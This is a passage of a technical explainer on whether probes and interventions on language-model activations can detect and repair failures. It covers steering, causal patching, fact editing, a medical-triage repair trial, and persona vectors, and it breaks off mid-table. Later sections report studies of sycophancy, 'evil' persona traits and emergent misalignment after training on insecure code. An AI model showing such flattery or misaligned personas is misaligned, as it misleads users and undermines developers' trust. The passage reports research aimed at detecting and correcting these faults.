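| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In 10 of the 12 cases, the near-best detector steered less strongly than the mean difference, often only a quarter as strongly. The 1.30 for Gemma is mostly due to a drop in the mean difference's effect, from 0.56 to 0.19, when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt to match the texts.

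The exact direction that steers best varies much more than the separation does. For sentiment with different texts, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. With matched texts, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat the mean difference in the main experiment, but some did at other layers. An engineer therefore can't take the best value of λ from one setting and reuse it in others.

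The geometry of the two-feature example explains much of the separation. The 0.74 there is the cosine of the angle between the detector and the mean difference, which is 1 when the directions are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. In the real models, this cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46 at the detector end. Pushing in that direction disturbed unrelated text less, so the researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard within the budget, but this didn't make up for the smaller cosine. If only movement along the mean difference matters, multiplying the cosine by the relative strength of the push predicts the steering effect. For truthfulness at λ = τ, this gives 0.38 in Llama, 0.33 in Qwen and 0.33 in Gemma, against measured values of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.64. Across the whole family, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.91 or higher in every case. The geometry gives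 only relative effects, so somebody still has to steer along the mean difference once and measure the result.

The internal direction that best detects a failure may not be the one that changes it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that one direction both detected and controlled a model's output format. For hallucination, a dedicated direction separated fake cases from real ones perfectly, but the direction that changed the model's behaviour was a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7. The cosine between the detection and control directions was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. A cosine alone is a poor way to predict whether a behaviour can be steered, and the paper uses it only to describe the gap between detection and control.

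These experiments cover few concepts, and Sadeghi and Becker measured shifts in answer probabilities, which can occur without changing the model's answer. Their directions also come from a formula, whereas most probes in use are trained classifiers, whose directions may be somewhat different.

### A push that changes the answer to "I don't know"

Even a good steering direction may not produce the change an engineer wants. Sadeghi and Becker gave the same three models 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled five more. They then computed the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one, and steered towards "unknown".

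The effect depended on how consistently the model repeated its wrong answer. Errors were "uncertain" if the wrong answer appeared in at most two of the five samples, and "confident" if it appeared in at least four. Steering turned an additional 44%, 30% and 18% of the uncertain errors into "I don't know" in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but only 5%, 4% and 2% of the confident ones. It also replaced about 7%, 3% and 1% of correct answers.

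Steering rarely corrected an answer. Each model made between 33 and 71 errors for which one of the samples had been correct. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these, and a random push with the same side effect did about as well (6%, 6% and 9%). This is what one would expect if steering changes whether the model answers but doesn't help it recall the fact. Steering is useful to an operator who prefers no answer to a wrong one, though not against confident errors. The probe's direction also worked nearly as well as the mean difference here. It raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points in Llama, and by as much as the mean difference did, or nearly as much, in the other two models.

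### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The detector and the mean difference are both computed from the statistics of the activations, without accounting for what the rest of the model does with them. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) instead measure how much a small change in the activations affects the probability that the model outputs words expressing a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal.

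Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to token i coming next, and let rᵢ be 1 if that token expresses the concept and 0 otherwise. The probability that the next token expresses the concept is the sum of rᵢpᵢ. Steering adds a vector v to the activations. This changes the logits, the model's raw scores for the tokens, by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations.

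A model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If the logits change by small amounts Δzᵢ, each probability changes by

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − average Δz)

where the average weights each token by its probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average. Adding up the changes for the tokens that express the concept gives

change in concept ≈ Σ rᵢpᵢ(Δzᵢ − average Δz)

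This sum is the covariance between r and Δz, again weighting each token by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, and Δz is approximately Jv, so

change in concept ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment:

- Capacity, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the output at all. If later layers ignore the direction, it is close to zero.
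- Responsiveness, σ(r), depends only on the concept's current probability q, and equals √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.5 when q is one half and about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand.
- Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is whether the push raises the logits of the tokens that express the concept more than those of other tokens. If it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

A small value for any factor makes the whole product small. To test this, the researchers used mean differences to steer four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. They sorted the cases by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

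Only a few directions have much capacity to change the output. Shafran and Geva estimate that the output is sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the available dimensions, and that these directions vary with the context. Mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity than the directions of ordinary probes. A probe can therefore rely partly on values that later layers barely use.

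As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. If a model gives almost no probability to the right answer, a small push towards "correctness" is unlikely to produce it. This may partly explain why steering towards "unknown" had so little effect on confident errors.

Alignment explains why a direction that works on one prompt can fail on another. When Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for the same concept in different contexts, the directions were nearly at right angles in early layers. A direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the best local one. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", steering towards green has an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the end of the prompt. Although the last position has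 more capacity, steering at "green" has 3.2 times the estimated effect on the answer.

The researchers then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. This is good evidence that ordinary probes contain parts that help detection but do little for control. The restricted probes are less impressive as a steering method, because they often performed much like simple mean differences, which need no such training.

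The formula also has limits when the target is a failure. It is a first-order approximation, so it is most accurate for small pushes. It also needs a list of words that express the concept, which exists for refusal but not for a wrong line of code or an unnecessary deletion.

### Moving the probe without moving the outcome

Adding a probe's direction to a model's activations raises the probe's score by construction, so a higher score is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes a method that almost always pushes a probe's predicted probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001. The paper tests the generated text separately, because controlling the probe does not guarantee good output.

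Speech recognition is a clear test because word errors are easy to count. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied three speech recognisers, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Probes could detect a speaker's recorded sex or gender, accent and, less accurately, age from the models' activations. The researchers steered the models' activations for speakers in a higher-error group towards those for a lower-error group, to see whether errors would fall.

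In one Wav2Vec2 setting, steering pushed male speakers' activations towards the female class. A probe at the next layer then classified 99.87% of these clips as female, up from 8.09%, but the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. Later layers undid nearly all of the change in classification. By the last layer, 40.56% of the clips were classified as female, compared with 39.67% without steering.

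Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 settings they had picked after a wider search. The largest reduction in error rate was 0.68 percentage points, for Spanish speakers in HuBERT, whose error rate was 8.66 points above that of English speakers. That reduction came from only 36 clips. Even these small reductions are probably overestimates, because most of the settings were chosen because they had looked promising.

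The probes here detect membership in a group that has more errors, not the errors themselves. The group may differ in recording quality or in the difficulty of what people said, so moving its activations towards another group's might not help even if the steering worked perfectly. This is the same confounding as in the checking-step example, but inside the model.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning about logic problems. The probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, it scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time, so it had learned more than which questions were hard. But steering the model along directions from earlier probes of it did not improve its answers, nor did giving it more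 computation on questions that a probe marked as hard. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, since pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank. These negative results cover only the methods and strengths that Kirin tried, on one family of small models.

### When probe directions do steer

In other experiments, directions from probes do change behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user's instructions, such as when one demands JSON (a structured data format) and the other demands plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. A probe on its activations predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy. Predictions based only on the kind of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%, so much of the probe's accuracy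 did not require access to the model's internals.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts and tried several steering directions. They counted only coherent replies, because one setting had seemed to double compliance while 98.3% of its output was repetition. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of coherent replies.

| Steering direction | Coherent replies that follow the system prompt |
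| --- | --- |
| None | 13.2% |
| Most separable direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ | 15.6% |
| Single-conflict probes, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

The direction that separated the classes best was almost useless for steering, and it also caused refusals and repetition. This fits the two-feature example, where cancelling noise makes the best detector a worse direction for steering. Averaging the probes may help because they share something common to all the conflicts, while their noise-cancelling weights differ and partly cancel out. This explanation is a guess, since Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not test it. They also did not steer along the mean difference, so nobody knows whether it would have worked as well. The average had no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction, and the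 steering results come from one model.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect with an ordinary probe for correct answers. They added the probe's weights, scaled to unit length, to the activations of Qwen2-7B and tested the model on 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the strongest steering towards correctness and 61% with the strongest steering away from it, a difference of 9.1 points between the two extremes before rounding. The same comparison gave a difference of 0.8 points for a random direction and 0.3 points for a direction perpendicular to the probe.

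Across six models, the swing ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. It exceeded the swing from the right-angle direction by 4.1 to 9.6 points, so the effect came from the probe's direction and not from disturbing the model in general. But part of each swing comes from making the model worse, so an operator would gain only the rest, about four points in Qwen2-7B.

These results are compatible with those of Sadeghi and Becker, who found that detectors can steer, though usually less strongly than the mean difference. Cho and colleagues did not compare steering with detectors to steering with the mean difference.

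Cho and colleagues also deleted the probe's direction in five models, and detection fell to chance, so linear detection depends on that direction. They did not measure the models' answers in this test, so it does not show whether the models need the direction to answer correctly. The direction may also be specific to one kind of question. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions, and the researchers did not test whether steering carries over to them.

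### Using a detector to choose where to steer

An engineer who wants to steer a model also has to choose a layer, and can't always save work by picking the one with the most accurate probe. Bourrel and colleagues ranked the layers of each speech model by probe accuracy and by the largest reduction in errors from steering at that layer. For age in HuBERT, the rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. For sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the best layers were 9 for the probe and 23 for steering.

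Probe accuracy is therefore a sensible way to decide which layers and directions to try first, but not a reason to skip the others. A detector shows that the activations contain some information about the failure, so the detector's direction, the mean difference and averages of several probes are all worth trying there. Choosing between them requires steering the model with each direction and counting failures, with side effects held equal and random directions as a control. Activation patching, which swaps in activations from another input, can also test whether a layer affects the outcome. If none of the candidates reduces failures, the probe can still be useful for deciding when to stop a run or ask a human.

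## Do repairs aimed at a model's internals reduce its failures?

Some of these repairs reduce failures, but the results are uneven. In a trial on medical triage, the most successful of four methods corrected about a quarter of the hazards that a model had missed, while another did no better than random changes. Researchers report more success with internal directions that represent character traits such as flattery. They can use these directions to predict how training will change a model and to help prevent the change. Causal experiments on the network give better evidence of where to intervene than a probe's accuracy does, but a part that matters in one kind of experiment may be a poor target for another kind of repair.

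### Experiments inside a network

Researchers can stop a network partway through its computation, change some of its activations and let it finish. In ablation, the simplest such experiment, they set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy a component's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

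The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose a triage model has two components, A and B, which both equal 1 when a message describes an emergency and 0 when it is routine. One version recommends urgent care if either component is 1, and another only if both are. On ordinary messages, both versions always make the same recommendation.

| Experiment | Either component is enough | Both are needed |
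| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency message, with A ablated | Urgent care | Routine care |
| Routine message, with A copied from an emergency | Urgent care | Routine care |

In the first version, ablating A changes nothing, even though A alone is enough to trigger the recommendation. In the second version, copying A into a routine message changes nothing, even though the model can't recognise an emergency without it. Ablation tests whether the model needs a component, and patching in this direction tests whether the component is enough to produce the behaviour. Real networks often resemble the first version. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes ablations that fail to change behaviour because other pathways compensate.

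Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of an input into a part that passes through a component and a part that bypasses it. Let Y(x, a) be 1 if the model recommends urgent care when the message is x and A has the value a. Let x be 0 for a routine message and 1 for an emergency, and let a₀ and a₁ be the values that A normally takes for each. Then

total effect = Y(1, a₁) − Y(0, a₀)

indirect effect = Y(0, a₁) − Y(0, a₀)

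direct effect = Y(1, a₀) − Y(0, a₀)

The patching experiment in the table measures the indirect effect. In the first version of the model, all three effects equal 1. In the second, the total effect is 1 and the direct and indirect effects are zero. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total in either version, so when components interact, there is no single answer to how much of a behaviour one of them explains.

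Interchange interventions test the more detailed hypothesis that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They come from causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a complicated one. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies them to tasks such as judging whether a price falls within a range. A simple algorithm for this task compares the price with each limit and answers yes if it passes both comparisons.

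Suppose one prompt asks whether a $5 item costs between $2 and $8, and a second asks whether it costs between $6 and $9. The price is above the lower bound in the first prompt but below it in the second. Researchers copy the activations thought to hold the result of the lower-bound comparison from the second run into the first. If they have the right algorithm and the right activations, the model should now answer no to the first prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

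A single neuron rarely holds the whole result, so a search procedure looks for a group of directions to swap. If the rows of a matrix Q are these directions, at right angles and of unit length, the new activations are

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_first + QᵀQ r_second

The first term keeps the part of the first run outside the chosen directions, and the second term adds the second run's values along those directions. The search optimizes Q so that the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

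### Matching the claim to the evidence

According to Joshi and colleagues, a patching experiment shows that changing certain components changes a model's average behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the model needs those components or that no others would have the same effect. Similarly, steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but the model may not normally use that direction to produce it.

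An engineer often doesn't need these stronger claims. A repair works if it reduces failures, even if other repairs would work too. But the engineer does need the effect to carry over to the inputs that users will send, and it may not if the explanation behind the repair is incorrect.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates from English to Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in the data is male and every male person is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men, and experiments on this data can't show which. Removing the neuron's influence might help if it responds to doctors, because the model is then relying on a stereotype, but would damage correct translations if it responds to men. Testing the model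 on sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs would distinguish the two explanations.

More precise experiments don't always narrow the explanations down to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Some methods also produce explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network to see how much of the result appears there too.

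Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers worded 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models. They used a language model (Claude Opus 4.5) to classify which level of Pearl's scheme each claim's method could support and which level its wording implied. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had wording that could imply more than the method supported (95% interval about 44% to 63%). Typically, researchers had intervened on a model, for example by patching, but wrote as though they had found the only mechanism, for instance by calling it "the circuit".

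The result depends on how one reads a few common words. The study treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read something from the activations. The share falls to 47.0% if 12 claims that merely follow such conventions no longer count. Seven language models, including the one used originally, repeated the classification and agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for the size of the gap, where 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 43 claims checked against the original papers, 16% needed corrections.

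The study measures wording, so it is not evidence that the findings are false. Its most worrying result for choosing repairs is that 23 of the 36 claims based only on observation implied that the researchers knew the model's mechanism. An engineer who took such a claim at face value would be basing a repair on a correlation.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Even good causal evidence about one intervention may be little help in predicting the effects of another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed this by testing whether finding where a language model holds a fact helps an engineer decide where to change it. The study used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

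To find the facts, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. When researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then copy activations from the clean run into the noisy one, for one token and a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

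tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p clean − p noisy)

An effect of 1 means that the copied activations restore the answer completely, and 0 means that they do nothing.

Next, Hase and colleagues used an existing method called ROME to edit the model's weights at one layer so that the model would complete the prompt with a false answer. They repeated this at nine different layers. Edits did not tend to work better where the tracing effect was larger. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edits' success was slightly negative at ROME's usual layer (−0.13) and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the edits' success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

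Those percentages may understate tracing's usefulness, because ROME worked so well at almost every layer that there was very little variation for tracing to explain. At every layer tested except the last, it achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left tracing more room to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

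Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing and editing are also different interventions. Tracing estimates P(true answer | do(restore these activations)) for a damaged prompt, while an engineer wants to know P(new answer | do(edit these weights)) for a normal one. When the researchers made the editing task more like tracing, by using the damaged prompt and aiming for the true answer, the relationship became stronger but remained weak.

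More recently, Joshi and colleagues have proposed that some repairs need more precision than others. Steering may need only the right group of directions for a concept, while editing a single fact may require separating it from everything else in the group. This could explain why steering sometimes works where editing fails, though they present it as a question for research. They also cite evidence that edits can stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. Hase and colleagues' results come from short factual prompts and two small, old models.

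### Four attempts to correct a triage model

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested four repairs on a task where errors could hurt people. They gave two language models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged 144 of the cases hazardous.

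Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 (45%). A linear probe on Qwen's activations did much better, separating hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has knowledge that it does not act on. They tried four ways to make the models act on it.

Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, whose values engineers can set by hand. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose values differed most between detected and missed hazards of the same type. They tried five fixed settings for these concepts, from fully off to fully on, and two taken from cases where the model had detected the hazard.

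The second method used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, most of which should be inactive at any moment. The researchers trained one on the middle layer of Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then held the strongest 20 at the levels typical of detected hazards, or at twice those levels.

The other two methods pushed Qwen's activations along the mean difference between detected and missed hazards. One pushed at layer 22, where the two groups differed most in how strongly the activations favoured words such as "emergency". The paper calls this method activation patching, although it adds a direction to the activations instead of replacing them. The other method pushed at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

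The table gives the main results. Steerling-8B's results cover only the 132 hazards in the physician-written cases, while Qwen's cover all 144.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
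| Random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random push, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Switching off the hazard concepts corrected 17 errors, although it should have made detection worse if the model relied on those concepts. Intervening on random concepts corrected at least as many, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Without these random controls, the 17 corrections might look like a partial success.

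The gains from the stronger pushes seem more likely to be real. At strength 5, the push at layer 23 gained ten cases, while a random push lost six. The gain was largest at strength 10, where the recovery rate was 24%, the disruption rate was 6%, and the share of hazards detected rose from 45% to 56%. The researchers ran out of computing time before they ran a random control at that strength.

The zeros for the sparse autoencoder are harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the changes. However, even random features and doubled strengths left every output unchanged, and a bug that kept the intervention from taking effect would also produce that result. The autoencoder was also weak. The researchers trained it on 62,662 sets of activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, and an average of 1,455 features were active at a time. The trial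 therefore shows little about what a well-trained autoencoder could do.

Lee and colleagues describe a more successful use of named concepts. A model graded knee arthritis from X-rays, and its accuracy improved significantly after experts made corrections. The experts could judge the X-rays themselves, so they supplied information the model was missing. Basu and colleagues instead set the concepts to fixed values or to averages from other cases, which contain no such information about the patient.

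### What the triage trial counted as an error

Basu and colleagues graded replies by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor" or "emergency room". A reply that told a care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider could count as a missed hazard. With a better list of phrases, Qwen's detection rate rises from 45% to 73%, or about 105 of 144 hazards. About half of the 79 replies counted as misses may therefore have been correct but worded differently. The list also covers only emergency and urgent medical care, but 21 of the hazards were privacy concerns.

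The researchers argue that this does not bias the estimated effects because the same grading applies with and without steering. That seems too optimistic, because they computed the steering direction from the difference between "detected" and "missed" hazards, and it may partly reflect how the model phrases its advice. Some of the 19 corrections could then be changes in wording that don't improve the advice.

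The results also cover only hazardous cases. Steering the model towards replies that mention danger could make it raise more false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases, 40 of which Qwen was already flagging before steering. The researchers also tested steering on the same cases they had used to compute the directions, which tends to make a method look more effective than it is.

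The probe's AUROC of 0.982 needs similar caution, because it measures how well the probe detects hazards, not how well it detects the model's errors. The mean difference between detected and missed hazards is closer to a forecast of failure, and its AUROC was only 0.81. Part of the higher figure may come from the mix of cases. Hazards made up 66% of the physician-written cases but 6% of the real messages, so a score that only recognised which set a case came from would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe also reached 0.96 at the model's first layer, which suggests that the words in a message are a strong indicator of a hazard.

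The paper also miscalculates the gap between the probe and the model as 53 percentage points, by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. By the original grading, the probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and Qwen's replies were correct in 70%. Unlike Qwen, the probe was trained on physicians' labels for these kinds of cases.

When the probe detects a hazard that the model's reply does not mention, the software could still send the case to a person, as Basu and colleagues suggest. The trial tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and changed only their activations, so it is unknown whether stronger models would respond better or whether changes made during training would work better.

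### Persona vectors

Training can change a model's character in ways its developers did not intend, and a single direction in the model's activations can be used both to forecast such a change and to repair it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for traits such as malice ("evil"), sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and a tendency to hallucinate. The Decoder reports that the tests used open models including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

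A persona vector is the mean difference between a model's activations when it shows a trait and when it does not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that engineers can produce one automatically from just a plain-language description of the trait. Instructions based on the description lead the model to show the trait in some replies and avoid it in others.

To forecast the effect of a set of training examples, engineers compare each example's reply with the reply that the model would have given to the same prompt. If v is the persona vector scaled to unit length, the projection difference is

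average of (activations for the training reply − activations for the model's own reply) · v

A large positive value is a sign that training on these examples will strengthen the trait. Engineers can calculate it before training and use it to find the examples responsible.

Engineers can subtract the same vector from the activations after training to suppress the trait. They can also add it during training, which steers the model towards the trait they want to avoid. In a simplified example, the model's replies have a value of 1 along the vector for sycophancy, while the training examples have a value of 3. Ordinary training would change the weights until the replies also reached about 3. If engineers add 2 along the vector throughout training, the model can match the examples without that change to its weights. When they remove the addition before release, the replies return to about 1.

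Persona vectors probably work for both purposes partly because of how engineers make them. A probe for failures learns from any difference between failed and successful cases, including difficulty. For a persona vector, engineers use instructions to vary the trait deliberately, so the two groups of replies should differ in fewer other ways. The model can also already produce both kinds of reply. This makes a trait easier to change than a wrong answer, which the model may lack the information to correct.

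If the projection difference flags some of the training examples, retraining without them is the way to find out whether they were responsible.

### Choosing which features to change

When nobody has described the fault in advance, engineers first have to find a feature to change. OpenAI studied this problem in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other situations. OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a feature for what it calls a misaligned persona.

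*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the two-step method behind this earlier work. The first step compares a model before and after the harmful training and selects the features whose activations changed most, because steering with every feature would take too long. The second step steers with the selected features and samples many replies to see which ones affect the misbehaviour.

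A shortlist based on changes in activation can miss important features, because a large change may have little effect on the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's paper instead uses attribution, which multiplies the change in a feature by the feature's estimated effect on the output per unit. Suppose feature F rises by 5 units in misaligned replies and each unit adds 0.01 to the score of a bad reply, while feature G rises by 1 unit and each unit adds 0.3. Ranking by change in activation puts F first, but attribution puts G first, with 0.3 against 0.05 for F. Attribution is an approximation that is most reliable for small changes, so engineers still have to test the selected features by steering with them.

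Activating a feature may repair a fault even if suppressing that feature doesn't cause it. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers examined the 1,000 features whose activations fell most after the harmful training. Reactivating some of these features restored good behaviour in the misaligned models, but many of the most effective ones had only a limited ability to make the original model misbehave when suppressed. Likewise, in the triage example at the start of this section, a component that is enough to trigger the right recommendation can be unnecessary while the rest of the model is intact. An engineer who tested only whether suppressing a feature caused the fault could therefore miss a good repair.

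A simple alternative to repairs that use internal features is further training on a few hundred harmless examples, which can realign some misaligned models without any knowledge of the features involved. Comparing the two would show whether finding the features was worth the effort.

### Do causal features make better forecasts?

The causal experiments may be more useful for predicting failures than for repairing them. Huang and colleagues tested whether activations that cause correct answers also predict them better when conditions change. They used five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and changed each task's prompts in two ways, such as rewording or translating them. The correct way to solve each task stayed the same, but the model made more mistakes.

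The main method, counterfactual simulation, applies interchange interventions to new prompts. In the price example, the researchers take the activations that hold the result of a comparison in a new prompt and insert them into the model's runs on several prompts it is known to answer correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably made the comparison properly in the new prompt. The share of answers that change correctly is the forecast. The method needs no examples of past failures, but someone must first have worked out the algorithm and located its steps.

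The researchers compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe on the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUROCs for four of the ten changes, using the more accurate version of the confidence score for each.

| Task and change | Probe before the change | Probe after | Confidence after | Counterfactual simulation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price within a range, new currency format | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
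| Choosing the right name, new language | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | over 0.99 |
| Recalling a fact, new worked examples | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases. This matters for a deployed forecaster. In the first row, the probe was almost perfect on familiar prompts but lost much of its accuracy when the currency format changed. The causal method held up better, although a version that used the first few tokens of the reply instead of the parsed answer scored only 0.62 on the same prompts.

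The advantage was smaller when researchers understood less about how the model solves the task. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, the model's confidence predicted correct answers slightly better than counterfactual simulation did. Some activations in early layers also had strong causal effects on the answer but predicted failure poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not it later made a mistake.

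*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test, a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In early trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, both with wide margins of error. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Counterfactual simulation would be much harder to apply to these problems, because nobody has a complete algorithm for how a model solves them.

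Huang and colleagues did not try to correct the wrong answers. Because their method checks each step of the algorithm separately, an engineer could in principle use it to find which comparison had failed. That would be more useful for choosing a repair than an overall probability of error. The engineer could then insert the correct result at that step and count how many answers improve and how many correct answers become wrong.

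## How can a proposed fix be tested by experiment?

Developers can test a fix by replaying a failed agent run, which means restarting it partway through with one thing changed and seeing whether it now succeeds. Replays take little compute and start from real failures, but an agent may succeed on a second attempt even without the change. A change that rescues one run may also harm others once developers apply it to the whole system. For both reasons, a count of rescued runs means little unless developers compare it with what happens without the change.

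### Editing a failed run

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of debugging for systems made of several agents. Most of their experiments used Magentic-One, in which one agent, the orchestrator, makes plans and gives instructions to others, such as an agent that operates a web browser. DoVer, short for "do, then verify", works through the record of a failed run in four steps:

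1. A language model splits the record wherever the orchestrator made a new plan, because each plan begins a separate attempt at the task.
2. For each attempt, the model suggests which step went wrong and why.
3. The model turns this hypothesis into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the orchestrator gave another agent.
4. The software restores the system as it stood just before the suspect step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit and compares the results with the original run.

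A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. It counts as partially validated if the agents carry out the edit and get clearly further but still fail, and as refuted if they carry it out and get no further. The remaining hypotheses are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edited instruction.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
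| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
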